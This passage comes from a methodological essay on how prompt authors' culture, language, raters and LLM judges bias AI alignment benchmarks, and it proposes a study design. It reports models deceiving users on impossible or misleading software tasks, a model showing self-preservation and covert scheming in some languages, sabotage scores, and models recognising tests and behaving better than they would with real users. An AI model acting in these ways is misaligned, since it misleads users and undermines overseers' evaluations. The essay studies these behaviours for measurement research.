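| Political bias | −1.8 | 5 |
| Sabotage | +0.6 | 2 |
| Self-preferential bias | +0.4 | 2 |
| Stereotyping | +0.2 | 3 |
| Self-preservation | +0.1 | 2 |
| Delusional sycophancy | −0.1 | 0 |

Only political bias shows a consistent pattern, with lower scores for 11 of the 13 models. For the other behaviours, increases in some models largely cancel out decreases in others.

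Some scores were near the ends of the scale, which left little room for differences between countries. The three Claude models averaged 1.01 on delusional sycophancy and 1.09 on sabotage, and the two DeepSeek models averaged 8.93 on sabotage. Stable scores in these cases don't show that the country is irrelevant, because harder or easier scenarios might have revealed a difference.

### Did Sonnet change, or did the test?

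According to Ayad and colleagues, the scenarios without a country tested political bias along American lines, such as conservative versus progressive. Scenarios set in non-Western countries raised other issues, including religion and colonial history. Sonnet's two scores may therefore measure different traits, a problem called construct bias. A model could favour one side in American party politics but be neutral about religion in Egypt.

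Naming any country in a scenario could also reduce Sonnet's political bias. The United States is one of the 12 countries, so its score can help test this. A US score near 8.8 would suggest that American issues bring out the bias, while one near 2.7 would suggest that naming any country reduces it.

The judge might also detect a party-political slant more easily than a religious or colonial one. Neither this nor a generally harder set of baseline scenarios can fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether or not the scenario specified a country. The baseline scenarios therefore didn't produce high scores for every model.

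We think much of the drop most likely came from a change in what the test measured. The drop still matters to a developer, who would have called Sonnet strongly biased after one version of the test and nearly neutral after the other. When no country was specified, the scenario writer defaulted to American politics, so the test still wasn't neutral. A human author in the US could easily do the same, but *CuBEs* can't show whether they would, because a single model wrote the scenarios for every country.

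### What nine conversations per country can show

Each country's score for a model is an average of only nine conversations. Many of the published intervals extend about 2 points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 1 point for such an average. We used this figure to calculate how different 12 countries would look if a model behaved identically in all of them:

expected gap between highest and lowest = 3.26 × standard error

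The highest country would be about 3.3 points above the lowest by chance alone.

Ayad and colleagues report that scores for the four most changeable models varied by an average of 4.06 to 4.56 points between settings. Chance could produce most of a gap that size, but probably not all of it. For Kimi K2, the most changeable, we estimate that real differences between settings have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, roughly as large as the noise. (We subtracted the squares, because it is the squares of independent sources of variation that add up.)

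The setting probably matters for Kimi K2, but nine conversations are too few to show reliably which countries score high and which score low. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's sabotage score was 6.0 in Canada and 10.0 in Pakistan. That is weak evidence about either country, particularly since Ayad and colleagues chose this comparison as an extreme case.

In comparisons with the baseline, one side is more reliable because it averages about 108 conversations across the 12 countries. By our count, 14 of the 78 intervals for these comparisons exclude zero, and about 4 would do so by chance if no model's behaviour depended on the setting. Chance may account for more than 4, because the method used to calculate the intervals tends to make them too narrow with so few conversations.

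We also applied a stricter threshold to account for the 78 comparisons, and only four changes clearly passed it. One is Sonnet's drop in political bias. The other three are increases of 1 to 2 points from baselines near the bottom of the scale. One of these increases is in DeepSeek V3's self-preservation score, which was 1 in all nine baseline conversations, so the calculation included no uncertainty for that baseline.

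### Sycophancy in translation

*CuBEs* used only English. Other studies from 2026 measured sycophancy with prompts translated into several languages.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, collected 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told three older models that a friend held each opinion and asked whether the model agreed. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45 per cent of the opinions in Arabic and 18 per cent in English, while Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 21 per cent in Arabic and 3 per cent in English. The models' ranking also depended on the language. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed more often than the other two in French, at 43 per cent, but less often than either in Portuguese, at 2 per cent.

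Agreement isn't necessarily sycophancy, though. A model that agrees with a friend's worries about climate change might express the same view to someone who isn't worried. To show sycophancy, the researchers would need to put opposite opinions to the same model and see whether it agreed with both. Their results show that the models' stated opinions depend on the language, but not that the models are more sycophantic toward Arabic speakers.

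*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* avoids this problem by using factual questions. It separates cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer from cases in which its first answer was wrong, because a model that is weak in a language may change its answers often without being sycophantic. On one set of questions, Llama abandoned a correct answer in 23 per cent of trials and a wrong one in 41 per cent, so a simple count of changed answers would have confused sycophancy with lack of knowledge.

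The study also varied how the user objected. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer on the same questions, across six languages.

| How the user objected | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the answer was incorrect | 56% | 31% | 39% |
| Said most people disagreed | 41% | 47% | 17% |
| Expressed doubt and asked if the model was sure | 39% | 25% | 13% |
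| Made an emotional appeal | 60% | 41% | 16% |

A prompt author would find GPT more sycophantic than Qwen if the users in the prompts flatly contradict the model, but would find Qwen nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT if those users cite popular opinion. If people in different countries tend to object in different ways, their prompts could produce an author effect even with identical questions. The study didn't test whether people's objections differ by country.

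*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers 38 languages and six openly available models. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to two prewritten replies, one agreeing with the user and one refusing or disagreeing, instead of having the models write their own. In languages with plenty of training data, the models gave the agreeing reply the higher probability in 21 to 37 per cent of cases. In five languages that hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions, such as Khmer and Lao, they did so in 35 to 57 per cent.

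The study interprets this as a collapse of alignment, but a model that didn't understand the text would choose the agreeing reply about half the time. We averaged the six models' rates in those five languages and got 48 per cent. The rate also rose by similar amounts on harmless and dangerous topics, as one would expect if the models couldn't follow either. Random guessing doesn't explain every result, because some models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70 per cent of the time on dangerous topics in these languages, but a model might prefer a reply for its form without understanding it.

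### Deception and self-preservation in other languages

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 360 software tasks in Chinese and English. In half the tasks, the user asked for something impossible, such as proof that a program had no defects. A reply counted as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but presented the goal as achievable. In the other half, the user openly asked for help misleading someone, for example by reporting a failed launch as a success.

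| Type of task | Deceptive replies in Chinese | Deceptive replies in English |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible request | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Request to mislead others | 64.3% | 63.8% |

Neither average difference is statistically significant, but individual models showed gaps in opposite directions. On impossible requests, Qwen3.7-Max was deceptive 12.8 percentage points more often in English. On requests to mislead others, Gemini 3.5 Flash was deceptive 13.3 percentage points more often in Chinese. These gaps equal 23 and 24 of 180 matched tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance unless results differed between the two languages on most of the tasks.

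Pressure could have a much larger effect. When the user added threats or insisted that failure was unacceptable, GPT-5.5's deception rate on impossible requests rose from 2.5 to 55.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed below 4 per cent. An author who often writes prompts with an angry boss or a deadline could therefore reach a very different conclusion about GPT-5.5 from one who doesn't, whatever language the prompts are in.

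*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen3 model showed more scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own aims, in languages that probably made up less of its training data. One Gemini model conversed with it in six languages, and another graded the conversations from 1 to 10. Across five behaviours, the average score was 34 per cent higher in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese than in English and Chinese.

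Much of this difference comes from self-preservation. The model scored 3.4 for it in Spanish, 2.6 in Portuguese and 4.4 in Vietnamese, but exactly 1 in the other three languages. We calculate that excluding self-preservation reduces the difference from 34 to 18 per cent. The self-preservation scores are all multiples of 0.2, allowing for rounding, which suggests that they may be based on as few as five conversations per language.

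The division of languages is also debatable, since *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* puts Spanish and Arabic in the same well-resourced group as Chinese. These results come from one model under test and one judge, so they are a reason to test self-preservation in more languages but don't establish a general rule.

### Raters disagree about what counts

Every graded score depends on what someone counts as the behaviour. In the rating part of *CuBEs*, one text was about *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. Raters decided whether an AI that helped the user record symptoms was validating a delusion, even if it recommended medical explanations first. They could answer yes, partially or no, and a model had already written a reason for each answer.

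Raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than raters from the other countries. Most raters in every country were lenient about delusional sycophancy. But raters from the same country often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

With so little agreement and only five raters per country, majorities will differ by chance. Suppose 60 per cent of people in every country would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent no. We calculate that the majority of five raters would say yes in all 12 countries only about 1 per cent of the time. With 15 independent answers per country, roughly the number that *CuBEs* collected for each question, this would rise to about 6 per cent. The fact that all 12 countries agreed on just one of 11 questions is therefore weak evidence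 of cultural differences. Opposite majorities are better evidence, but Ayad and colleagues report them inconsistently. They count four questions with opposing answers in the text, but a chart caption lists eight on which all three answers appeared.

Larger studies give clearer evidence because raters in different places judged the same texts. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. Agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions.

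Davani and colleagues measured how distinctive each region was by dividing agreement within the region by agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa, where people agreed with each other about a third more than with outsiders, and 1.00 in the region that includes China, where they agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. Disagreement between individuals was much larger than the differences between regions. It was also larger than it would be for typical comments, because the researchers chose half of the comments from ones that had divided earlier raters.

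Raters' average strictness can vary more clearly across countries than their agreement does. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports average scores above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina but below 0.6 in China. Choosing different raters could therefore double the average score for the same texts.

The closest large dataset for conversations with chatbots is DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one part, people in the United States and India rated the safety of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In the other part, 104 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, so a difference between groups can't come from one group seeing worse conversations. Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation. Researchers can repeatedly draw samples of that size from DICES to see how much the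 result depends on who is in them.

### Judges that flatten differences

Using one LLM judge everywhere removes the variation between human raters but imposes the judge's own standard. In *CuBEs*, Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority label in 67.7 per cent of cases, with an agreement score of 0.63. Its labels and those of the other candidate judges varied less between countries than people's labels did, and tended towards a single common standard.

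Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, found a similar problem with images. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered questions about 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings. Agreement was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture a picture showed, but they disagreed about how good or suitable the item was. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while Chinese people see it as fresh and reliable.

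The six AI judges in this study rarely used the two lowest ratings on the five-point scale. On 213 pictures that the Americans had rated 2 or lower, the judges gave such low ratings only 10 to 24 per cent of the time. Telling them to judge as an American raised this to only 22 to 27 per cent. The judges' ratings were closer to the Chinese ones overall, but partly because the Chinese raters gave the disputed pictures higher ratings. Lee and colleagues had selected many of the pictures to divide the two groups, so disagreement in everyday ratings is probably smaller.

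The language of a reply can also affect its score. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated replies from English into five languages and had six models judge every version. Each judge's safety verdicts on replies to violent and criminal requests matched across languages 85 to 97 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on whether a reply was culturally sensitive matched only 58 per cent of the time. *JuICE* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges often defaulted to middling scores in languages with little training data.

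A drift towards the middle of the scale would raise low scores. Almost all of Truong and colleagues' scores were in the lower half, so such a drift could explain part of the increase they found. They checked ten graded conversations in each language by hand and found the scores reasonable, but a check that small could miss a shift of half a point.

### How rater differences can pass for prompt differences

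Suppose a model flatters users equally in reply to prompts from Ohio and Seoul, but American raters give this level of flattery a 6 and Korean raters give it a 4. (The scores are invented.)

| | American raters | Korean raters |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Ohio prompts | 6 | 4 |
| Replies to Seoul prompts | 6 | 4 |

A team that had Americans rate the Ohio replies and Koreans rate the Seoul ones would report a gap of 2 points and might attribute it to the prompts. Rater differences can also hide a real gap. If the Seoul prompts produced more flattery, enough to raise any rater's score by 2 points, the Korean raters would give those replies a 6 and the two sets would look the same.

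Giving an LLM judge different rules for each country can have the same effect. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how well 13 models answer questions from children aged 7 to 11. They used the same questions each time but told the models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, and had a judge score the replies for cultural fit using rules specific to that country.

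All 13 models scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. The models may adapt better to Nigeria, but such a uniform result could also mean that the Nigerian rules are easier to satisfy. Scoring the same replies under all four sets of rules would test this. If replies written for a child in Pakistan scored higher under the Nigerian rules, the rules would explain at least part of the gap.

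## How to design a study that isolates the author's effect

None of the studies so far had people from different countries write alignment prompts from the same definition and then separated the authors' influence from the effects of the language, the setting and the raters. Psychologists have run a similar experiment on their own research. Its results show how much can depend on who writes the materials, and its design would suit a study of prompt authors.

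### Fifteen teams with the same five questions

*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) had 15 teams of researchers write materials for five research questions, such as whether people trust a negotiator less after an extreme first offer. Up to 13 teams worked on each question, and the study had 64 sets of materials in all, including those from the original, unpublished studies. The teams worked separately, and their instructions stated each question neutrally and left out the original result so that nobody would write materials to confirm it.

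Landy and colleagues then gave about 7,500 people in the United States one randomly chosen set of materials per question. Because assignment was random, different results for the same question had to come from the materials or chance. The table shows the effects for four of the questions in standard deviations. We calculated the last column from the published variances.

| Claim | Average effect | Spread of true effects between designs |
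|---|---|---|
| People admit to automatic prejudices | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| People admire someone who works without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| League rules matter more than the law in judgments of doping | 0.07 | 0.20 |

For four of the five questions, materials from different teams gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. Chance accounted for between 1 and 24 per cent of the variance among designs, depending on the question. When Landy and colleagues repeated all the studies with another 7,500 people, the two sets of 64 results had a correlation of 0.92. Some of that correlation reflects differences between the questions, but most of the differences between designs were clearly not due to chance.

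All five original findings reappeared with the original materials, but only two held up across the teams' designs. Similarly, a developer could get the same score every time they reran a benchmark and still not know what result another author's prompts would have given.

The question about prejudice shows how wording can produce such a result. In the original questionnaire, people agreed that they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they couldn't prevent. Other teams asked differently, and overall their participants didn't admit to prejudice. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers such as "sometimes" made the original statements easy to agree with.

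In Landy and colleagues' study, the size of a team's effect on one question didn't help predict the size of its effect on another, though the question itself mattered a good deal. If prompt authors behave the same way, someone whose prompts draw out a lot of flattery won't necessarily draw out more harmful answers, and a study of one trait can't establish a general author effect. But each team usually wrote only one set of materials per question, so the study couldn't separate a team's habits from chance features of a single set. To separate them, a study of prompt authors needs many prompts from each person.

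To check whether badly written materials from some teams explained the results, Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to rate how informative each set was. The results barely changed without the 18 sets that scored below 5 out of 10. They acknowledge that recruiting teams through their own contacts and allowing only short online questionnaires probably made the designs more alike, and that five questions are too few to show how much designs vary in psychology as a whole. Some of the designers worked in China, Colombia and Germany, but the article doesn't compare results by country.

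*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) used more teams to test a single question, whether competition makes people behave less morally. The researchers drew 50 designs at random from 95 submissions, and 45 of the selected teams delivered a working experiment. Across 18,123 participants, the average effect was −0.09 standard deviations, and the designs' true effects varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.17. We estimate that 95 per cent of such designs would have true effects between −0.42 and +0.25. The teams' ratings of each other's designs explained almost none of this variation, though the evidence that effects varied was weaker among the better-rated half.

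Two people from the same town might therefore write prompts that give quite different scores.

### Who writes which prompts

Here is how a study could compare authors from South Korea and the United States on flattery. (The numbers of people and prompts are ours.)

Researchers from both countries first agree on one definition, for example that flattery is praise beyond what the user's work deserves. They write it in both languages and check that the two versions match. The instructions shouldn't hint at the expected result. The definition also has to be specific, because Landy and colleagues warn that teams given a vague idea will fill it in with their own assumptions. To find out how much vagueness contributes to the gap between countries, the researchers could give half of the authors in each country a short definition and the other half a longer one with examples. If the longer version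 shrinks the gap, benchmark developers have an easy way to reduce it.

Twenty people in each country then write prompts without seeing each other's work, using AI tools or testing their prompts on a model. Testing is ruled out because the Korean security benchmark refined its prompts on American models in English, and part of the prompts' effect seems to have disappeared in translation.

Each author writes two batches of ten prompts. For the first, authors receive only the definition and choose everything else. For the second, the researchers assign the subjects, and every author sets five prompts in South Korea and five in the United States. The free batch comes first so that the assigned subjects don't influence it. Before writing each free prompt, authors also note its subject and setting, so that the researchers can see what each group set out to test. Weidinger and colleagues similarly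 had their red teamers commit to a topic before starting a conversation.

The gap between countries in the free batch is the whole author effect, including the choice of subject and setting. The assigned batch removes those choices, so

part due to choice of subject and setting = gap in free batch − gap in assigned batch

If the gaps were 12 and 5 points, for example, 7 points would come from what the authors chose to write about. This is approximate because people may write less naturally about a subject someone else picked.

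An American who has never worked in Seoul may get the details of a Korean office wrong, and such mistakes are also part of the author effect. To separate upbringing from local knowledge, the researchers could add a third group, such as Americans who have lived in Korea for years.

The study also needs to separate the authors' effect from that of their languages. Korean authors write in Korean and American authors in English, and translators put every prompt into the other language. The researchers compare the two groups' results within each language and average the two differences. Translation may make prompts clumsier, but each group's average includes both the original and the translation of every prompt, so the effect of translation cancels out if it is equal in both directions. The researchers could test whether it is by having bilingual authors write some prompts directly in each language.

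To measure the effect of rewording alone, new writers, about ten from each country, reword 100 of the prompts. For each prompt, one writer from the original author's country and one from the other country each produce a new version with the same subject, setting and request. If rewording by someone from the same country changes the score by 8 points on average, and rewording by someone from the other country changes it by 9, culture adds little to the effect of rewording.

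Every prompt also needs a harmless counterpart, as in the Korean security benchmark. In a test of flattery, the counterpart can be the same message with excellent work attached, so that the user deserves praise. If the Korean prompts draw more praise for both weak and excellent work, they have probably made the model warmer in general. If they draw more praise only for weak work, the model has become less honest.

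### Checking the prompts and scoring the replies

Before any model answers, reviewers from both countries rate how well each prompt fits the definition and how severe it is, without knowing who wrote it. For flattery, severity could mean how bad the user's work is. Researchers drop prompts that fall below a preset limit and report how many each group lost. Removing names won't always hide an author's nationality, but in the assigned batch a Korean setting no longer reveals it.

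Lee and colleagues did similar reviews with a checklist that covered whether the language was natural, the intent was unchanged and the local substitutes were equivalent. They also adapted the scoring questions along with the prompts. Where a scoring question mentioned Groom Lake, an American military test site, the Korean version named the Anheung Test Site. Without this step, a model could lose or gain points because a scoring question still referred to the other country.

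Matching prompts on severity can remove part of the effect the study is meant to find. If Americans tend to write about terrible cover letters and Koreans about slightly awkward emails, that difference is one way authors influence the score. The researchers should therefore report the score gap both before and after matching.

Raters from both countries then score replies to both groups' prompts, in random order. If the study needs a single verdict, it can use a procedure from Weidinger and colleagues. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their scores were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings, and this study should too, because a merged verdict would hide any difference between Korean and American raters.

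Each model answers every prompt five times, since its reply can change from one run to the next. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free prompts by Koreans and Americans | Definition | Whole author effect |
| Assigned prompts by Koreans and Americans | Definition, subject, setting | Wording and choice of details |
| One prompt in Korean and English | Author and content | Language, including any damage from translation |
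| Rewordings by a compatriot and a foreigner | Subject, setting, request | Cultural part of the wording |
| One reply rated by Koreans and Americans | Prompt and reply | Raters |

### A model with authors and prompts as samples

A mixed model estimates these influences together. In its simplest form,

score = average + author culture + setting + language + model + author + prompt + error

Author culture, setting, language and AI model are fixed effects, meaning the researchers want to know about these particular countries, languages and models. Author and prompt are random effects, so the researchers treat them as samples from larger pools and estimate how much the members of each pool differ.

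In an invented example, the average flattery rate is 30 per cent. A Korean author adds 4 points, a Korean setting subtracts 3, the Korean language subtracts 5, and the AI model being tested adds 6. This author's prompts score 8 points higher than those of other Korean authors, and this prompt scores 20 points below the author's usual level. The expected rate is 30 + 4 − 3 − 5 + 6 + 8 − 20 = 20 per cent, or about one flattering response in five runs.

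For pass-or-fail scores, researchers usually put the same kind of sum through the logistic function from the Rasch model, which keeps the predicted probability of passing between 0 and 100 per cent. Human ratings also need a fixed effect for the rater's country and a random effect for the individual rater.

The statistical model also needs an interaction between author culture and setting, to test whether authors get different results when they write about home, and one between author culture and AI model, to test whether the gap between author cultures is larger for some AI models than for others. Individual authors may also vary in how their prompts affect each AI model, so that variation needs its own random effect. If the researchers leave it out, they will be too confident about any change in the AI models' ranking.

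With only two countries, the culture term measures just the difference between South Korea and the United States. To draw conclusions about culture in general, researchers would need to include authors from many countries and treat the countries as a sample as well.

### Why the authors have to count as a sample

If the researchers treated authors as a fixed effect too, they could learn how these 20 Koreans compare with these 20 Americans, but not what would happen with 40 different people.

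The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made the same argument about words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). An experimenter might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to many people and find that they read the nouns faster. The usual analysis would test whether the result holds for other people, but not whether it holds for other nouns and verbs, because it treats the chosen words as if they were all the words in the language.

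The choice of analysis can determine whether a study finds an effect. In seminar slides, Schuurman (2011) gives an example of an effect that was significant when the analysis treated only participants as a sample, but not when it treated both participants and items as samples (p = 0.195). In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, the simpler tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that the stricter tests are too cautious when items differ little.

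Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, replied that many researchers had misunderstood Clark. In Schuurman's summary of the reply, the simple analysis is good enough if experimenters carefully match the items across conditions, or rotate them so that every item appears in every condition. Assigning the topics that authors write about provides some matching between prompts. But nobody can rotate authors between countries, and two people of the same age and education can still write very differently.

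### How many authors and prompts

If each country has A authors who write P prompts each, and a model answers each prompt R times, the standard error of the difference between the countries is

SE = √(2(σa²/A + σp²/AP + σr²/APR))

Here σa is how much authors from one country differ in their average scores, σp is how much one author's prompts differ in score, and σr is how much repeated runs of one prompt differ. The first term shrinks only with more authors.

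For an illustration, we set σa at 10 percentage points and σp and σr at 30 each, with five runs. (For a pass-or-fail score, these values together correspond to an average failure rate of about 26 per cent.) With 5 authors writing 40 prompts each,

SE = √(2(100/5 + 900/200 + 900/1,000)) = √50.8 ≈ 7.1 points

With 20 authors writing 10 each, the first term falls from 20 to 5 and the other two stay the same, so the standard error is √20.8, or about 4.6 points.

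A common rule is that a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level, which requires a difference of at least about 2.8 standard errors. Every design in the table has 200 prompts per country. The last column shows how often researchers would report a difference that doesn't exist if they accounted for variation among prompts and runs but ignored variation among authors.

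| Authors per country | Prompts per author | Standard error | Detectable difference | False alarms if authors are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 14.5 | 41 | 66% |
| 5 | 40 | 7.1 | 20 | 37% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.6 | 13 | 16% |
| 40 | 5 | 4.0 | 11 | 11% |

With one author per country, the researchers couldn't calculate the standard error, because they couldn't measure how much authors differ. With only five, the estimate of σa is uncertain, and allowing for that raises the detectable difference from 20 points to about 23.

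Adding prompts or runs can't make up for having too few authors. With five authors per country and five runs per prompt, the standard error is 7.1 points. Fifty runs per prompt would reduce it only to 7.0, and even an unlimited number of prompts would leave it at 6.3.

These inputs are guesses, and σa matters most. With 20 authors per country, the standard error would be 3.6 points if σa were 5 points and 7.1 if it were 20. A pilot study would help estimate σa, but a small one would not help much. With five authors per country, an estimate of 10 would be compatible with true values from about 7 to 19.

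Earlier results suggest how large an effect a study might need to detect. In the African benchmark by Akinode and colleagues, prompts by authors in Nigeria had an attack success rate about 17 points above that of the original prompts, though the authors weren't the only difference. A study with 20 authors per country would probably detect a gap that large. Weidinger and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points between members and outsiders in how often the model broke either rule, and the same study could easily miss a gap of that size. Detecting it would take about 91 authors per country with ten prompts each.

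### Rules to fix in advance

The researchers should pre-register their rules and name one main result, such as the gap in the free batch averaged over all the models.

Researchers first need to define "no effect". A non-significant gap isn't enough, because a small study will rarely find anything significant. In an equivalence test, they choose the largest gap they would consider negligible and check whether the gap's whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The limit should depend on how people use the benchmark. If buyers choose between models whose scores are 6 points apart, an author effect of 5 points is not negligible. Here are four invented results with a limit of 5 points in either direction.

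| Estimated gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 to 22 | There is a difference, and it is probably large enough to matter |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| 4 | −5 to 13 | Undecided |

Researchers usually use a 90 per cent interval for the equivalence test, because it corresponds to two tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each end of the range. Using one here would not change the conclusions in the table.

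Showing that an effect is negligible takes far more authors than detecting a large one. With 20 authors per country and the inputs above, the 90 per cent interval extends 7.5 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed gap of zero would not rule out a true gap of up to 7.5 points. If the true gap is zero, the study would need about 143 authors per country, writing ten prompts each, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points. Showing that it is smaller than 10 points would take 36 authors per country.

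The researchers also need a rule for deciding when the choice of authors changes the ranking of models. A developer may not care that Korean authors' prompts raise every model's flattery score by 8 points if the best model stays the best. Suppose, however, that model A flatters in 30 per cent of cases and model B in 38 per cent with the American prompts, but A flatters in 41 per cent and B in 33 per cent with the Korean ones. The choice of authors then determines which model looks better. The researchers should count this as a reversal only if the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero with each set of prompts.

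Six models form 15 pairs, and a few pairs with similar scores will swap places by chance. To measure how many, the researchers can repeatedly compare ten random Korean authors with ten other Koreans, do the same for the Americans, and count the swaps. They then compare ten Koreans with ten Americans in the same way. Only swaps beyond the usual number within a country would be evidence of a cultural effect.

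Rankings may be more stable than scores. Dhar and colleagues selected half of their mathematics questions by difficulty and found that this half ranked models almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.97 for models not used in the selection. But their models varied widely in ability, and the order of six leading models with similar scores could change much more easily.

A third rule should cover gaps that come from only a few prompts. With 200 prompts per country, ten prompts that always fail instead of never failing are enough to produce a gap of 5 points. The researchers could decide in advance to remove the 5 per cent of prompts that contribute most to the gap and see how much of the gap remains. This will always shrink the gap, so they need to do the same with gaps between random groups of authors from the same country for comparison. They should also leave out one author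 at a time, because a gap that disappears when one person's prompts are removed isn't a difference between countries.

The translated and reworded prompts allow a more exact test because each has a matching version, so the researchers can look for differential item functioning. Dhar and colleagues set their threshold so that no more than about 5 per cent of flagged items should be false alarms. A benchmark developer can rewrite the flagged prompts if a handful of them account for most of the gap, but needs a different mix of authors if the gap is spread over nearly all the prompts.

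### Costs and weak points

Forty authors writing 20 prompts each would produce 800 prompts. Twins and translations would bring the total to 3,200, and running each prompt five times would give 16,000 replies per model, or 96,000 for six models. An LLM judge could score all of them, and people from both countries could rate a random sample to check the judge's scores. If a prompt and its twin took half an hour to write, the authors would need 400 hours. Translation, review and human rating would take more time.

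Landy and colleagues concede that their approach is inefficient, since the same money could fund first tests of many more ideas. They think it is most useful for important findings that researchers have established with only one method. By that standard, a study of prompt authors should start with a benchmark that already affects which models people release or buy. The free batch alone would also be a cheaper first study. If it showed no meaningful gap, the researchers could postpone separating the causes, although opposing effects might still be cancelling out.

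Recruitment can create a gap between countries that has nothing to do with culture, for instance if one country's authors are mostly students. The researchers should use the same criteria in both countries, recruit beyond their own contacts, and draw authors at random within groups defined by age, education and experience with AI. Huber and colleagues' random draw is a good model, but 5 of their 50 teams still failed to deliver. The researchers should also report dropouts by country, especially if the prompts involve abuse or violence, which some people would rather not write about. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time, so nobody earned more by rushing.

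Authors who know they represent a country may also write in stereotypes. A Korean author, for example, may mention kimchi and strict bosses in every prompt. To reduce this, recruiters can describe the project as a study of how people write prompts and explain the cultural comparison afterwards, with an ethics committee's approval. They can also ask authors to imagine a particular person they know. To check for stereotyping, readers could guess the author's country from the free prompts and from ordinary messages that people in each country have sent to chatbots. If the guesses are much more accurate for the prompts, the authors have probably exaggerated.

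Stereotypes are harder to deal with in foreign settings, where an American may know little about Korea beyond clichés. Giving every author the same short fact sheet would help. Local reviewers could also correct mistakes, but the study should test the original prompts as well, because benchmark authors make such mistakes and correcting them removes part of the author's effect.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. This would distort the comparison if one group's prompts looked more like tests. For example, if the American authors write short, blunt prompts and the Korean authors write long messages full of everyday detail, the model might flatter less in reply to the American prompts only because it detected that they were tests.

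To check whether test recognition contributes to the gap, researchers can ask the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, how likely it is that the user is a tester. They can also search its written reasoning for mentions of tests, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They then compare Korean and American prompts that the model rated as equally likely to come from a tester. If the gap is smaller among these prompts, recognition probably explains part of it. That part still affects the published score, but it doesn't reliably show how the model treats real users in either country.
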